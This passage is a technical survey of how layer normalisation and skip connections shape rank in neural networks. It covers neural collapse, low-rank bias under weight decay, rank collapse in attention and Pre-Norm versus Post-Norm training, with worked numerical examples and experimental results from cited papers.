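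*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) derives a related effect on the weight matrix that follows LayerNorm. If the inputs to this matrix always sum to zero, adding a constant to every entry of a row does not change the output, so a matrix with m rows has m directions that do not affect the loss. The paper measures complexity by the local learning coefficient, which in the simplest models is half the number of parameters, and shows that LayerNorm lowers it by exactly m/2 per normalised layer. With 768 inputs, this reduction is at most 1/768 of the matrix's parameter count. RMSNorm does not lower the coefficient.

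This difference seems to matter little in practice. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), language models with 64 million parameters had almost the same validation loss with LayerNorm as with RMSNorm, 9.38 against 9.32 after training on 1 million tokens and 3.63 against 3.64 on 118 million. On 1 million tokens, the model with LayerNorm memorised its data, reaching a training loss of 0.12. Replacing the normalisation with DyT, a function that squashes each number into a fixed range, limited the memorisation and lowered the validation loss to 6.82. On 118 million tokens, DyT gave a higher validation loss than LayerNorm, at 4.31. So in the small-data runs, LayerNorm did not lead a model that could memorise its data to a solution that generalised.

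## Which solution is cheapest when skip connections and layer normalisation are combined

Skip connections let a network pass features from block to block without adding to the weight decay penalty, and layer normalisation fixes the length of those features. Theoretical results show that, in classifiers with both, the solution with the lowest sum of training loss and weight decay penalty approaches a pattern called neural collapse as the network gets deeper. The rank of this pattern depends on the number of classes.

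### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied classifiers that keep training after they have stopped making errors on the training set. The last-layer features, which the final weight matrix turns into one score per class, then settle into a regular pattern:

- All examples of a class get the same feature vector, the class mean.
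- The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and these angles are as wide as possible.
- Each row of the final weight matrix points in the same direction as the mean of its class.

The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those of ten classes form a simplex, the equivalent shape with ten corners. To find its angles, take ten vectors of length 1. The squared length of their sum is 10 plus 90 times the average cosine between two of them. A squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/9, which corresponds to an angle of 96.4°. The vectors reach this limit only if they add up to zero. Any one of them is then minus the sum of the other nine, so the simplex spans only nine dimensions.

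If a network represents each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 by 64 numbers, its feature matrix can have rank up to 64. After neural collapse it has rank 9. The nine non-zero singular values are equal, so the effective rank and the stable rank are also 9.

### The unconstrained features model

Most of the theory of neural collapse uses a simplification called the unconstrained features model. It leaves out the layers that compute the features and treats the features themselves as variables that training can set freely. Súkeník and colleagues use a version for networks with LayerNorm. If X is the matrix of features, with one column per example, Y the labels and W the final weight matrix, the problem is to

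minimise L(WX, Y) + (λ/2)‖W‖²

where every column of X has length √d and entries that sum to zero. LayerNorm enforces exactly these two conditions on vectors of d numbers.

All examples of a class face the same choice, so they can share the same best feature vector. It remains to place one vector per class. For ten classes, three possible arrangements are

- the simplex, which has rank 9,
- five perpendicular axes with a class at each end, which has rank 5,
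- ten equally spaced points on a circle, which has rank 2.

The simplex, the five axes and the circle all allow perfect classification, but they need final weights of different sizes. If the feature vectors have length 1 and the correct class must score at least 1 more than any other, the squared weights in W sum to at least 8.1 for the simplex, 10 for the five axes and 274 for the circle, where neighbouring classes are only 36° apart. Súkeník and colleagues prove that the simplex is optimal in this model under cross-entropy. Under squared error, with no bias in the last layer, the best arrangement puts the ten classes at right angles and has rank 10.

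The model includes no penalty for producing the features. In a real network, the earlier layers have to turn each input into its feature vector, and weight decay penalises the weights that do this. If the simplex needed much larger weights in those layers than the circle does, the model would give the wrong answer.

### The theorem for residual networks and transformers

Súkeník and colleagues prove that in deep networks with skip connections and LayerNorm this extra cost can vanish. As the number of blocks L grows, the last-layer features and weights of every global optimum approach an optimum of the unconstrained features model. Under cross-entropy or squared error, that means neural collapse. The distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly like 1/√L, so halving it takes about four times as many blocks. The theorem makes several assumptions:

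- Weight decay applies to all weights except the embeddings and the biases.
- Every class has the same number of examples. In a residual network all training inputs are different, and in a transformer the same context always has the same label.
- The feedforward branch of each block has a single weight matrix, and the decay rate λ does not change with depth.

The first assumption probably matters little. The network normalises the output of the embedding straight away, so an embedding a thousand times smaller would produce the same features with almost no penalty. In Boix-Adsera's linear networks, which have no normalisation, the penalty on the embedding did affect the preferred rank.

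The proof compares the lowest loss of the network with that of the model. The network's loss is the model's loss plus the penalty on the weights in the blocks, so it can never be lower than the model's minimum. The proof must then find block weights that produce the optimal features and whose sum of squares tends to zero.

LayerNorm gives the features the same length at every block, so a branch moves a feature vector by a distance proportional to the size of the branch's weight matrix. Moving the features a total distance D in L equal steps then requires a total squared weight of about D²/L, ignoring constants, just as amplification needed less total squared weight when spread over many single-matrix blocks. For D = 10, the total is 10 with 10 blocks and 0.1 with 1,000 blocks. A fully connected network cannot reduce its total squared weight this way, because each layer needs substantial weights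 just to copy the features.

The proof moves the training examples one at a time, using one group of blocks to move each example's feature vector along a smooth curve to a point near its target. The weight matrix responds to the direction of that example, and a negative bias makes the ReLU output zero for every other example, so their feature vectors don't change. After all the examples have moved, one more group of blocks per class moves the examples in that class closer to their shared target.

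This construction proves that the penalty can vanish, but it needs very many blocks. Súkeník and colleagues bound the penalty of the first stage by 32π²dλN/(L₁m²), where N is the number of examples, L₁ the number of blocks per example and m a margin that keeps the examples apart. With 50,000 examples, d = 64, λ = 0.005 and a margin of 0.1, the bound falls below 1 only with more than 500 million blocks per example. An optimal network would move all examples at once and need far fewer blocks, but the proof does not establish how many.

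In a transformer, the features of a token also depend on the tokens before it. The key and query matrices have to be small for their penalty to vanish, so attention gives nearly equal weight to all earlier tokens. A plain average would lose their order, so the construction uses the embedding to scale each position by a different power of two, which gives different contexts different averages. All attention layers after the first can be zero, and the rest of the transformer works like a residual network.

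LayerNorm also makes the comparison between arrangements meaningful. Without it, a deep network could lengthen its features while adding almost nothing to the loss, and shrink W in proportion. The total loss would then approach zero for both the circle and the simplex, so neither would be better in the limit.

The theorem is for Post-Norm networks, but Súkeník and colleagues show how to adapt the proof to Pre-Norm, which also normalises the features before the final weight matrix. The result extends to any fixed number of layers at the end of the network, such as the last five, but not to a fixed fraction of the layers, such as the last tenth. It does not determine the rank of the weight matrices inside the blocks.

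### Blocks with two matrices

In ordinary transformers, whose feedforward blocks have two matrices, extra depth does not reduce the squared weights needed for the move, just as it does not for amplification. They sum to about 2D at any depth, and getting closer to perfect collapse as L grows adds a term proportional to ln L. Súkeník and colleagues therefore need a different condition for these networks, in which the decay rate on the final matrix stays fixed while the rate on all the other penalised weights shrinks faster than 1/ln L.

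They also explain why some such condition is necessary. Suppose a feature vector is a distance ε from its collapsed position. The loss is flat near the optimum, so moving the vector the rest of the way reduces the loss by only about ε². With two matrices per block, the move increases the regularisation penalty by about λε. If λ = 0.005 and ε = 0.001, the loss falls by 0.000001 and the penalty rises by 0.000005, so the network with the lowest total stops short of collapse. With one matrix per block, the increase in the penalty is also proportional to ε², and it shrinks with depth.

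Reducing the decay rate on all the weights together does not help either, because the benefit then shrinks along with the penalty. The theorem does not cover transformers trained in the common way, with the same decay rate for the blocks and the final matrix at any depth. Súkeník and colleagues show that for some datasets the optimal solution for such a transformer does not approach collapse, but they leave open what that solution looks like in general.

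### Experiments on images and text

Súkeník and colleagues trained networks with 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 blocks and feature vectors of 64 numbers. They ran each setting with five random seeds for 5,000 passes through the data. They trained residual networks and vision transformers to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST handwritten digits, and a Pre-Norm transformer to classify IMDB film reviews. The decay rate was 0.005 for networks with one matrix per block.

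They measured three departures from neural collapse in the last layer:

- the variation within classes divided by the variation between them,
- the distance of WWᵀ from the pattern of a simplex,
- the average misalignment between features and the matching rows of W.

All three measures shrank as depth increased, for both images and text. At larger depths they fell roughly as a power of the depth, in agreement with the theory. The condition on two-matrix blocks also mattered in practice. Two-matrix residual networks came closer to collapse with depth on MNIST when the decay rate was 0.005/L. With a constant rate of 0.0025, the measures hardly changed with depth.

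These results are good evidence that gradient descent follows the predicted trend in fairly small networks. The text experiment is less informative about rank. The film reviews fall into two classes, so a collapsed network has two opposite feature vectors, which have rank one. This is the lowest rank a classifier can have, so the task cannot distinguish a preference for neural collapse from one for minimal rank. Some runs were also unstable, and the results include only those that converged. The transformers all had one matrix per feedforward block, so the standard two-matrix transformer remains untested.

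### Without skip connections, collapse is too expensive

In deep networks without skip connections, weight decay favours solutions of lower rank than neural collapse. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) showed this in a deep version of the unconstrained features model, which has several weight matrices after the free features instead of one. With more than two layers or more than two classes, collapse in all of these layers is not optimal. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extended the result from squared error to cross-entropy.

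With linear layers, the scores are a product of matrices, so the formula for fully connected linear networks gives the smallest sum of squared weights. The table lists the results for the three arrangements of ten classes. The feature matrix counts as one of the factors because weight decay in this model also applies to the features. Each entry is the smallest sum of squares per matrix at which the correct class always scores at least 1 higher than every other class.

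| Matrices in the product | Simplex (rank 9) | Five axes (rank 5) | Circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 11 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

The simplex is the cheapest of the three for two matrices, the five axes for three to five, and the circle for six or more. Garrod and Keating used the arrangement with paired classes to prove that collapse is not optimal with three matrices and at least six classes, or with four or more matrices and at least four classes. They also proved that it is not optimal with ReLU layers, but that result requires more layers or more classes, and a technical assumption about how ReLU changes the average feature vector.

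With skip connections, the comparison in the first row of the table holds at any depth. Súkeník and colleagues point out that a deep model of this kind can implement the two-matrix solution in its first layer and set all its other weights to zero. The extra layers then copy the scores without adding to the weight norm, so greater depth does not favour lower-rank solutions.

Without skip connections, depth eventually removes every dimension that the classifier doesn't need. Two dimensions are always enough, because each class can have its own point on a circle. Garrod and Keating prove that if the decay rate shrinks faster than 1/L as the depth L grows, and the optimal score matrix is scaled to a fixed length, all but at most two of its singular values shrink exponentially with depth. If the decay rate shrinks more slowly than 1/L, the whole optimal score matrix goes to zero.

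Garrod and Keating also trained a ResNet-20 that ended in a head of extra fully connected layers without skip connections. With a linear head and weight decay, the average scores for the ten classes had 4 significant singular values on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 9 in a collapsed network. The skip connections in the rest of the network did not prevent the head from lowering the rank.

### Depth without weight decay

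*The Implicit Bias of Depth*, by Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, trains the deep linear model on cross-entropy without weight decay. As in other classifiers trained this way, gradient flow moves towards solutions of the margin problem, which minimises the same sum of squares as in the table. Low-rank arrangements therefore again have a smaller sum of squares than the simplex, even though the loss has no explicit penalty. The simplex remains a local optimum.

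Multiplying low-rank matrices together shrinks them less than multiplying higher-rank matrices of the same Frobenius norm. If four matrices of norm 1 each have nine equal singular values of 1/3, their product has singular values of 1/81 and a norm of 0.037. If they each have two equal singular values of 0.71, their product has singular values of 1/4 and a norm of 0.354. The low-rank network's scores are therefore almost ten times as large for the same weight norm. Larger scores reduce the cross-entropy loss once every example is classified correctly, so the network becomes more confident even though its classes are closer together in angle.

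Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis prove that, in the limit of infinite depth, the best arrangement places the classes evenly around a circle. The proof compares only solutions in which each class has a single feature vector, all these vectors have the same length, and the score matrix has no negative eigenvalues. This arrangement is an example of a softmax code, a concept from *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). A softmax code places K points on a sphere so that the smallest distance between any point and the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex shape that contains them) is as large as possible. That distance is 0.19 for ten points on a circle and 1.11 for ten points forming a simplex.

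Jiang and colleagues introduced softmax codes for networks whose features have too few dimensions to fit a simplex. A simplex for ten classes needs nine dimensions, so a network with only two arranges the classes on a circle instead. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, deep linear models with enough dimensions for a simplex still learned lower-rank arrangements. Their margins closely matched those of shallow networks restricted to the same rank, which suggests that depth selects softmax codes at other ranks too.

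### Which arrangement gradient flow reaches

To follow the whole course of training, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis used a special starting point that keeps the singular vectors fixed, with a number of classes that is a power of two. For small singular values a, and with constants absorbed into the units, the equation is

da/dt = a^(2L/(L+1)) (1 − a)

where L is the number of weight matrices after the features. This is the singular-value equation for a product of L + 1 matrices. With L = 1, singular values of 0.1 and 0.01 grow by 90% and 99% of their own size per unit of time, so the smaller one catches up and the network approaches collapse. With L = 2, the rates are 42% and 21%, so the larger one pulls ahead.

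The simplex becomes stable later, once the singular values sum to more than (K − 1)(L − 1)/(L + 1). With 16 classes, this threshold is 5 at L = 2 and 10 at L = 5. By then, a network may already have moved towards a low-rank arrangement, which can also be stable. In the experiments with 16 classes, the final effective rank fell from 15 at L = 1 to about 4 at large depths, the lowest rank this starting point allows. Larger starting weights led to higher final ranks.

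Width has the opposite effect. In a very wide network with random starting weights, the singular values of the scores initially grow at nearly equal rates, in the pattern of a simplex. Depth then has little initial difference between them to amplify, so training can reach the stable region with high rank. The same model can end with high or low rank. With ten classes, L = 3 and a width of 100, one run ended with an effective rank of 8.9 and another with 4.3.

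### Rank and test accuracy in ResNet-20

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis then tested the theory on ResNet-20 with a ReLU head and no weight decay. They varied the head's depth from one to eight layers at a width of 50 units, and its width from 50 to 200 units at a depth of three layers. They trained five networks per setting on 50,000 images, for 4,000 epochs on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, with batches of 10,000 images to stay close to full-batch gradient descent.

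With one layer in the head, the effective rank of the average scores was about 9, as neural collapse predicts. It fell with more layers, more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and generally rose with width. So depth can also lower the rank in a nonlinear head that follows a realistic feature extractor.

Across 45 of the MNIST networks, those with lower effective rank tended to have lower test accuracy, and collapsed networks generalised best. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis attribute this to the smaller margins of the low-rank solutions. They also note that a randomly initialised network can have a high effective rank and still generalise poorly, so rank alone cannot be the explanation. The 45 networks also differed in the depth and width of their heads, which may also have affected accuracy.

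In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse test performance, including when they reused the features for a new task.

These results make it more plausible that skip connections explain why neural collapse is so common in practice, as *The Implicit Bias of Depth* suggests. Rank fell when the added layers had no skip connections, and the argument about copying gives a reason to expect skip connections to prevent this drop. One could test this directly by adding skip connections to the eight-layer head and checking whether the rank returns to 9.

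### A rank set by the task

In this setting, skip connections and LayerNorm together therefore favour a particular rank, which is higher than the minimum needed to fit the data. Under cross-entropy with K classes, that rank is K − 1. With ten classes it is 9, although rank 2 would be enough to classify every training example. With a thousand classes it is 999, which is low for 4,096-dimensional features but almost full rank for 1,024-dimensional ones.

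The result about collapse usually does not apply to language models, because the same context can have many possible next tokens and the vocabulary can be much larger than the feature dimension. For example, a simplex for 50,000 tokens needs 49,999 dimensions, far more than a 768-dimensional feature vector has. If the other conditions hold, the last-layer features of the best deep network still approach an optimum of the unconstrained features model, but the theorem does not guarantee that their rank is below 768.

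### Global optima and gradient descent

A theorem about global optima identifies the solutions with the lowest loss, but it does not prove that gradient descent finds them. In Garrod and Keating's deep model without skip connections, gradient descent often ends at neural collapse even though low-rank solutions have a lower loss. Collapse became more frequent with wider networks or weaker weight decay.

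There are two proposed reasons why gradient descent reaches collapsed solutions rather than lower-rank ones. With weak weight decay, some collapsed solutions have no direction along which the loss curves downward, so gradient descent can get stuck there. In wide networks, the set of weights that produces collapse also has more dimensions than the sets that produce lower-rank solutions. With ten classes, it approaches 4.5 times as many as the set for a rank-two solution. Flatness did not explain the preference, since the ratio between the sharpness of collapsed solutions and that of the paired arrangement stayed constant as the decay rate went to zero.

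Other work addresses training more directly. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, prove that from almost any perfect fit there is a continuous path of decreasing loss to a global optimum where all examples of a class share the same features, but gradient descent may take a different path. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, prove that collapse emerges during training in wide networks that end in at least two linear layers. The simplex arrangement of the class means requires more linear layers than within-class collapse does. Their theorem does not cover the residual networks and transformers with LayerNorm for which Súkeník and colleagues identified the global optima.

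## How skip connections and normalisation preserve rank before training

In a classifier with skip connections and LayerNorm, the best solution has low-rank features, but before training the same components keep the rank high. Without skip connections, a deep transformer with random weights turns all its input tokens into nearly the same vector. This is called rank collapse, and it leaves gradient descent making little progress.

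### Why attention alone makes tokens alike

Attention averages the tokens' vectors using positive weights that sum to 1, so the averages lie closer together than the original vectors. If the weights were the same in every layer, the differences between tokens would shrink by a roughly constant factor per layer.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that attention on its own can collapse much faster than that. They measured the distance R between the matrix of token vectors and the nearest matrix whose rows are all identical. Attention computes its weights by comparing tokens, so when the tokens differ by a small amount R, the weights that two tokens use differ by only about R². The new vectors then differ by about R² times R:

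R_new ≤ c R³

The constant c grows with the size of the weights and with the number of heads (attention operations that run in parallel in a layer). With c = 1 and a starting distance of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. By comparison, halving the distance at each layer would leave 0.0625 after three. The collapse is doubly exponential because the exponent grows exponentially with depth.

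The bound guarantees collapse only if the weights and the starting distance are small enough, but Dong and colleagues found collapse well outside that range. They removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, Albert and XLNet and ran them on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The tokens quickly became alike in all three models, both before and after training. The feedforward layers did not prevent this, although in theory they can slow it by stretching the differences between tokens. This is not a fair test of the trained models, because removing the skip connections gives their feedforward layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

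### Paths through the network

A path decomposition writes the network's output as a sum over the paths a signal can take through the attention heads. Without skip connections, every path passes through one head in each layer. A network with L layers and H heads per layer then has H^L paths, and the tokens collapse along each of them. A skip connection lets a path bypass a layer, so the network also has C(L, k)·H^k paths that use attention in only k layers, where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose those layers. With six layers of two heads each, there are 1, 12, 60, 160, 240, 192 and 64 paths for k = 0 to 6.

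| Attention layers on the path | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths without skip connections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Paths with skip connections | 1 | 12 | 60 | 160 | 240 | 192 | 64 |

The single path of length zero carries the input to the output unchanged. Dong and colleagues used it to prove that infinitely many settings of the weights avoid collapse at any depth. The simplest setting makes all the value matrices zero, so attention contributes nothing. They proved only that collapse is avoidable, and left open the problem of finding a tight lower bound on the distance between tokens.

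They also trained small transformers on three tasks and then tested paths of each length separately. Paths through a single attention layer were over 80% accurate at memorising random binary labels, 60% at sorting letters and 65% at finding the corners of a set of points. Long paths did little better than guessing, so the trained models behaved like collections of shallow networks.

### Vanishing gradients and smaller branches

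Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, explained why collapse stops training. If all the tokens are identical, every weighted average of them is the same vector. Changing the queries or keys, which set the averaging weights, then has no effect on the output, so their gradients are zero. The value matrix still receives a gradient.

The problem begins before full collapse. The correlation between tokens, ρ, is roughly the average cosine of the angle between their vectors. In a simplified model with n tokens, the squared gradient of the queries is proportional to (1 − ρ)², and the squared gradient of the values is proportional to 1 + ρ(n − 1). With 128 tokens, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 makes the squared query gradient 100 times smaller and the squared value gradient about 115 times larger.

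Skip connections slow this alignment but do not stop it in very deep networks. At the start of training, attention is nearly uniform, so each layer adds the same vector to every token. The differences between tokens stay the same while the part they share grows. If the residual branches are not scaled down, the squared length of the shared part doubles at every attention layer. In the simplified model, the correlation between 128 tokens rises from 0 to 0.97 over 12 layers.

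Multiplying each branch by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, prevents this. The squared length of the shared part then grows by a factor of 1 + 1/L per layer, so its total growth never exceeds a factor of e ≈ 2.7 at any depth. In the same example, the correlation after 12 layers is 0.01. Noci and colleagues proved that without this scaling the correlation approaches 1 as depth grows, and that with it the limit stays below 1 unless the tokens were aligned from the start. The proof assumes uniform attention and no activation function or normalisation.

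With the scaling, a German-to-English translation model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and no normalisation layers scored 32.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. A standard Post-Norm model trained with the same optimiser scored 31.4. Also adjusting the scale of the attention scores raised the first model's score to 35.7, slightly above the 35.4 of a Post-Norm model trained with Adam.

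In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) deliberately caused the same failure in small Pre-Norm language models of 12 and 24 layers. After 1,500 steps of normal training, they gradually reduced the strength of the skip connections from 1 to 0.02. The tokens collapsed, and the loss rose to about 7.6, the level of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. In 17 of 18 networks, the gradient of the queries and keys was below 0.000001 in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Adding a loss term that rewarded higher rank did not help.

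Restoring the skip connections to full strength, without changing any weights, immediately raised the gradient of the queries and keys by a factor of about ten million or more in every block. When the strength rose gradually, all 18 networks regained their rank. This took skip connections at least 12 times stronger than the level at which collapse had set in, and the loss stayed 0.21 to 0.56 above that of healthy networks. With the skip connections intact, neither stronger weight decay nor larger starting weights caused a collapse.

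### The dispute over layer normalisation

In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024), Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues pointed out that LayerNorm multiplies the token matrix from the left, because each token is a row and LayerNorm rescales each row by its own factor. This multiplication cannot be merged into the value matrix. Dong and colleagues had written LayerNorm as a multiplication from the right, which can be absorbed into the value matrix and cannot raise the rank, and so concluded that LayerNorm plays no role in rank collapse.

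The collapse result also holds with attention masks, which limit the tokens that each token can attend to. A causal mask allows only the token itself and earlier tokens. Collapse still occurs if at least one token can influence all the others, directly or through a chain of tokens, but the guaranteed rate of collapse falls as the chain gets longer. If the smallest nonzero attention weight is 0.1, the bound on the differences between tokens shrinks by 10% per layer when the influence is direct and by about 0.5% per layer when it takes two steps.

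With LayerNorm, tokens still converge to one point if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors. Wu and colleagues proved that with other value matrices, tokens can settle into arrangements of any rank from one to full.

A simple example has two tokens with two numbers each. The first token is (0, 1) and attends only to itself. The second is (−0.5, −0.87) and averages itself with the first, which gives (−0.25, 0.07). The value matrix then adds twice the first number to the second, giving (−0.25, −0.43). This vector has the same direction as the original second token but half its length. LayerNorm, simplified here to rescaling, restores the length, so the second token stays the same at every layer. Without the rescaling, the second token is shorter at the next layer, so the first token dominates the average and the two tokens converge.

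The proof shows only that such arrangements exist, and in simulations few starting points led to them. In BERT with random weights, however, adding LayerNorm to pure attention was enough to keep the distance between tokens well above zero. Part of this effect may come from LayerNorm preventing all the vectors from getting shorter, which would also reduce the distance between them.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, reached what looks like a third answer, that LayerNorm leaves the rank exactly unchanged. The rescaling step cannot change the rank because it multiplies the rows of a matrix by non-zero numbers. The theorem also assumes that the mean subtraction removes no direction that the tokens use. This assumption fails when the tokens span the whole space, and LayerNorm then reduces the rank by one.

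Cirrincione states the main result for the affine rank, the number of dimensions that the differences between tokens span. The listed conditions are not quite sufficient for this result, because rescaling tokens to equal length can raise the affine rank in exceptional cases. For example, three tokens spaced evenly along a line that misses the origin have affine rank 1, but rescaling moves them onto an arc, where they have affine rank 2.

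These results mostly answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Source | Quantity | Finding about LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Distance from identical tokens over many layers | No role |
| Wu and colleagues | The same kind of distance | Collapse for some value matrices, any rank possible for others |
| Noci and colleagues | Correlation between tokens in networks with skip connections | Pre-Norm slows the rise; little effect once branches are scaled by 1/√L |
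| Cirrincione | Exact rank before and after one LayerNorm | Unchanged |

Dong and Wu disagree about whether LayerNorm plays a role, and Wu is right, because Dong's argument that it plays none puts the multiplication on the wrong side. The theorem about exact rank is compatible with Wu's result, because LayerNorm can leave the rank unchanged at each step and still change the inputs to the next attention layer, and so affect how far apart the tokens are many layers later.

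In *Lambda-Skip Connections*, Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024) note that the output of a network of finite depth has full rank with probability one, even when its tokens are almost identical. Cirrincione's related theorem, that adding attention to a skip connection raises the rank of almost every rank-deficient input, is therefore consistent with the finding that tokens align in deep networks. Arangath Joseph and colleagues also proved that strong enough skip connections keep the distance between tokens above a lower bound. The guarantee is weak, because the bound still shrinks at every layer and the tokens must start further apart in deeper networks.

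### Rank lost in branches and restored by skips

Token collapse concerns the vectors of one input, whereas Everett studied the input-output Jacobian of a stack of feedforward blocks with random weights. This Jacobian determines how well gradients can travel back through the network. It is a product with one factor I + βJ for each block, where J is the Jacobian of the block's branch and β scales the branch. Matrix multiplication and activation functions both lower the effective rank, so each J loses some directions, but the identity I, which comes from the skip connection, passes all of them on.

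Suppose a branch keeps one of two directions and loses the other, so its singular values are 1 and 0 and its effective rank is 1. Adding the identity raises the singular values to 2 and 1 and the effective rank to 1.89. Stacking ten such blocks gives singular values of 1,024 and 1, and the effective rank falls to 1.01. Skip connections thus restore much of the rank that each branch loses, but the remaining imbalance can still compound over many blocks.

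Everett showed this by placing a skip connection around every fourth block of a 48-block network. The effective rank fell across each group of four blocks and rose again at the skip connection. The rank collapsed without skip connections and declined smoothly with one around every block.

The effective rank of the network at initialisation depends on the branch-to-skip ratio, which is the size of the branch term βJ divided by the size of the identity. For a signal of standard length and a ReLU branch with M weight matrices randomly initialised at scale α, this ratio is about 0.71βα^M, so doubling both matrices of a feedforward branch quadruples it. β and α affect the effective rank only through βα^M.

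The rank of a branch's Jacobian also depends on the branch's hidden width, because ReLU sets about half the hidden units to zero. If a branch has 256 inputs and 256 hidden units, only about 128 units stay active, so the Jacobian's rank is at most about 128. With the usual fourfold expansion, about 512 stay active, and the Jacobian can have full rank.

### Why Post-Norm collapses and Pre-Norm levels off

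Post-Norm keeps the signal at a fixed length, so the branch-to-skip ratio is the same in every block. Under Pre-Norm the squared length of the signal grows in proportion to depth, because with random weights each branch adds a vector of roughly constant length that is nearly perpendicular to the signal. The ratio at block ℓ, leaving out the constant 0.71, is

βα^M / √(1 + ½(βα^M)²(ℓ − 1))

With β = α = 1, the residual branch's weight relative to the skip connection is 1 at the first block, 0.45 at the ninth, 0.2 at the 49th and 0.1 at the 199th. Later blocks are therefore closer to the identity and remove less rank.

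If the branch Jacobians point in unrelated directions, their squared sizes add across the network. Under Post-Norm the L squared sizes are equal, so their sum grows like L and the combined size of the branches grows like √L. Under Pre-Norm the squared sizes shrink like 1/ℓ, so their sum grows only like ln L and the combined size like √(ln L). At 384 blocks, the accumulated branches were 14 times the size of the skip path under Post-Norm and 2.4 times under Pre-Norm. The effective rank fell towards zero under Post-Norm and levelled off at a moderate value under Pre-Norm.

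Normalisation also removes a direction from the gradient, which could have caused the collapse. Everett tested this by treating the scale factor as a constant in the backward pass, so that the rescaling removed no direction. The rank still collapsed, and the removed directions accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank. A network with no normalisation lost rank as fast as a Post-Norm network. Its ratio of branch size to skip path size is also constant, because a ReLU branch grows in proportion to its input. Post-Norm networks therefore lose rank because they don't shrink the branches relative to the skip path as Pre-Norm networks do, not because Post-Norm itself destroys rank.

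Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, found the same contrast in attention layers. The ratio of the squared size of attention's contribution to that of the skip path is constant under Post-Norm and falls like 1/ℓ under Pre-Norm, as the square of Everett's ratio does. They also tracked token similarity, which is 1 when all tokens are identical. By their formula, one Post-Norm attention layer with standard starting weights raises a similarity of 0.5 by about 0.026. The feedforward layer that follows lowers it by at most 0.011.

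Their analysis also explains why collapsed Post-Norm networks do not recover during training. Updates to a collapsed network lengthen the vectors that enter each normalisation, and normalisation divides the gradient by that length during backpropagation. If each of the 96 normalisations in a 48-layer network removed 10% of the gradient, only 0.004% would reach the first layer. In experiments on 48-layer models, collapsed runs stayed near the loss of a model that predicts tokens by frequency alone.

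### The price in composition

Preserving rank this way weakens the gradient that trains blocks to work together. Multiplying out the Jacobian gives one term for every combination of branches and skips. The terms that pass through many branches carry this gradient, but they also lose the most rank. In a 48-block Pre-Norm network with β = 1, the largest terms passed through three branches, but with β = 1/√48 the largest term was the skip path alone.

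A network whose gradient flows almost entirely through the skips keeps its rank but trains like an ensemble of separate layers, while one whose gradient flows mostly through the branches loses the signal. Everett found that the effective rank depends on depth L and branch strength mainly through βα^M√L, so scaling the branches by 1/√L keeps the rank the same at any depth. Noci and colleagues had already derived this scaling from the alignment of tokens. Many leading models nevertheless keep the branch multiplier β at 1, which may mean that stronger branches are useful in practice. Even with β = 1, Pre-Norm weakens the later branches, and in trained language models the Jacobians of deep blocks are close to the identity.

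### Which networks train

Everett then trained networks of 12 to 384 blocks on CIFAR-10 images, with several scales of starting weights and a range of Adam learning rates up to 0.01. The table gives the highest learning rate at which a network still reached 40% test accuracy (guessing gives 10%).

| Network | 12 blocks | 48 blocks | 96 blocks | 192 blocks | 384 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm, every weight scale | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
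| Post-Norm, half-size weights | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Post-Norm, standard weights | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | none | none |
| Post-Norm, double-size weights | 0.003 | 0.0001 | none | none | none |

Pre-Norm networks started with an effective rank above 20% of the width and trained in every setting. Post-Norm networks that started at 1–2% scored close to chance. With standard weights, their best accuracy was 18% at 192 blocks and 10% at 384. The highest workable learning rate fell well before accuracy did, so a narrowing range of workable learning rates is an early sign of trouble.

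CIFAR-10 is easy enough that shallow networks do about as well on it as deep ones, so the experiment shows whether a network can train, not whether higher rank makes it better. The value of βα^M√L alone does not predict which networks train. It is about 14 for the Post-Norm network with standard weights and 192 blocks, which failed, and about 111 for one with weights four times as large and 48 blocks, which reached 40%.

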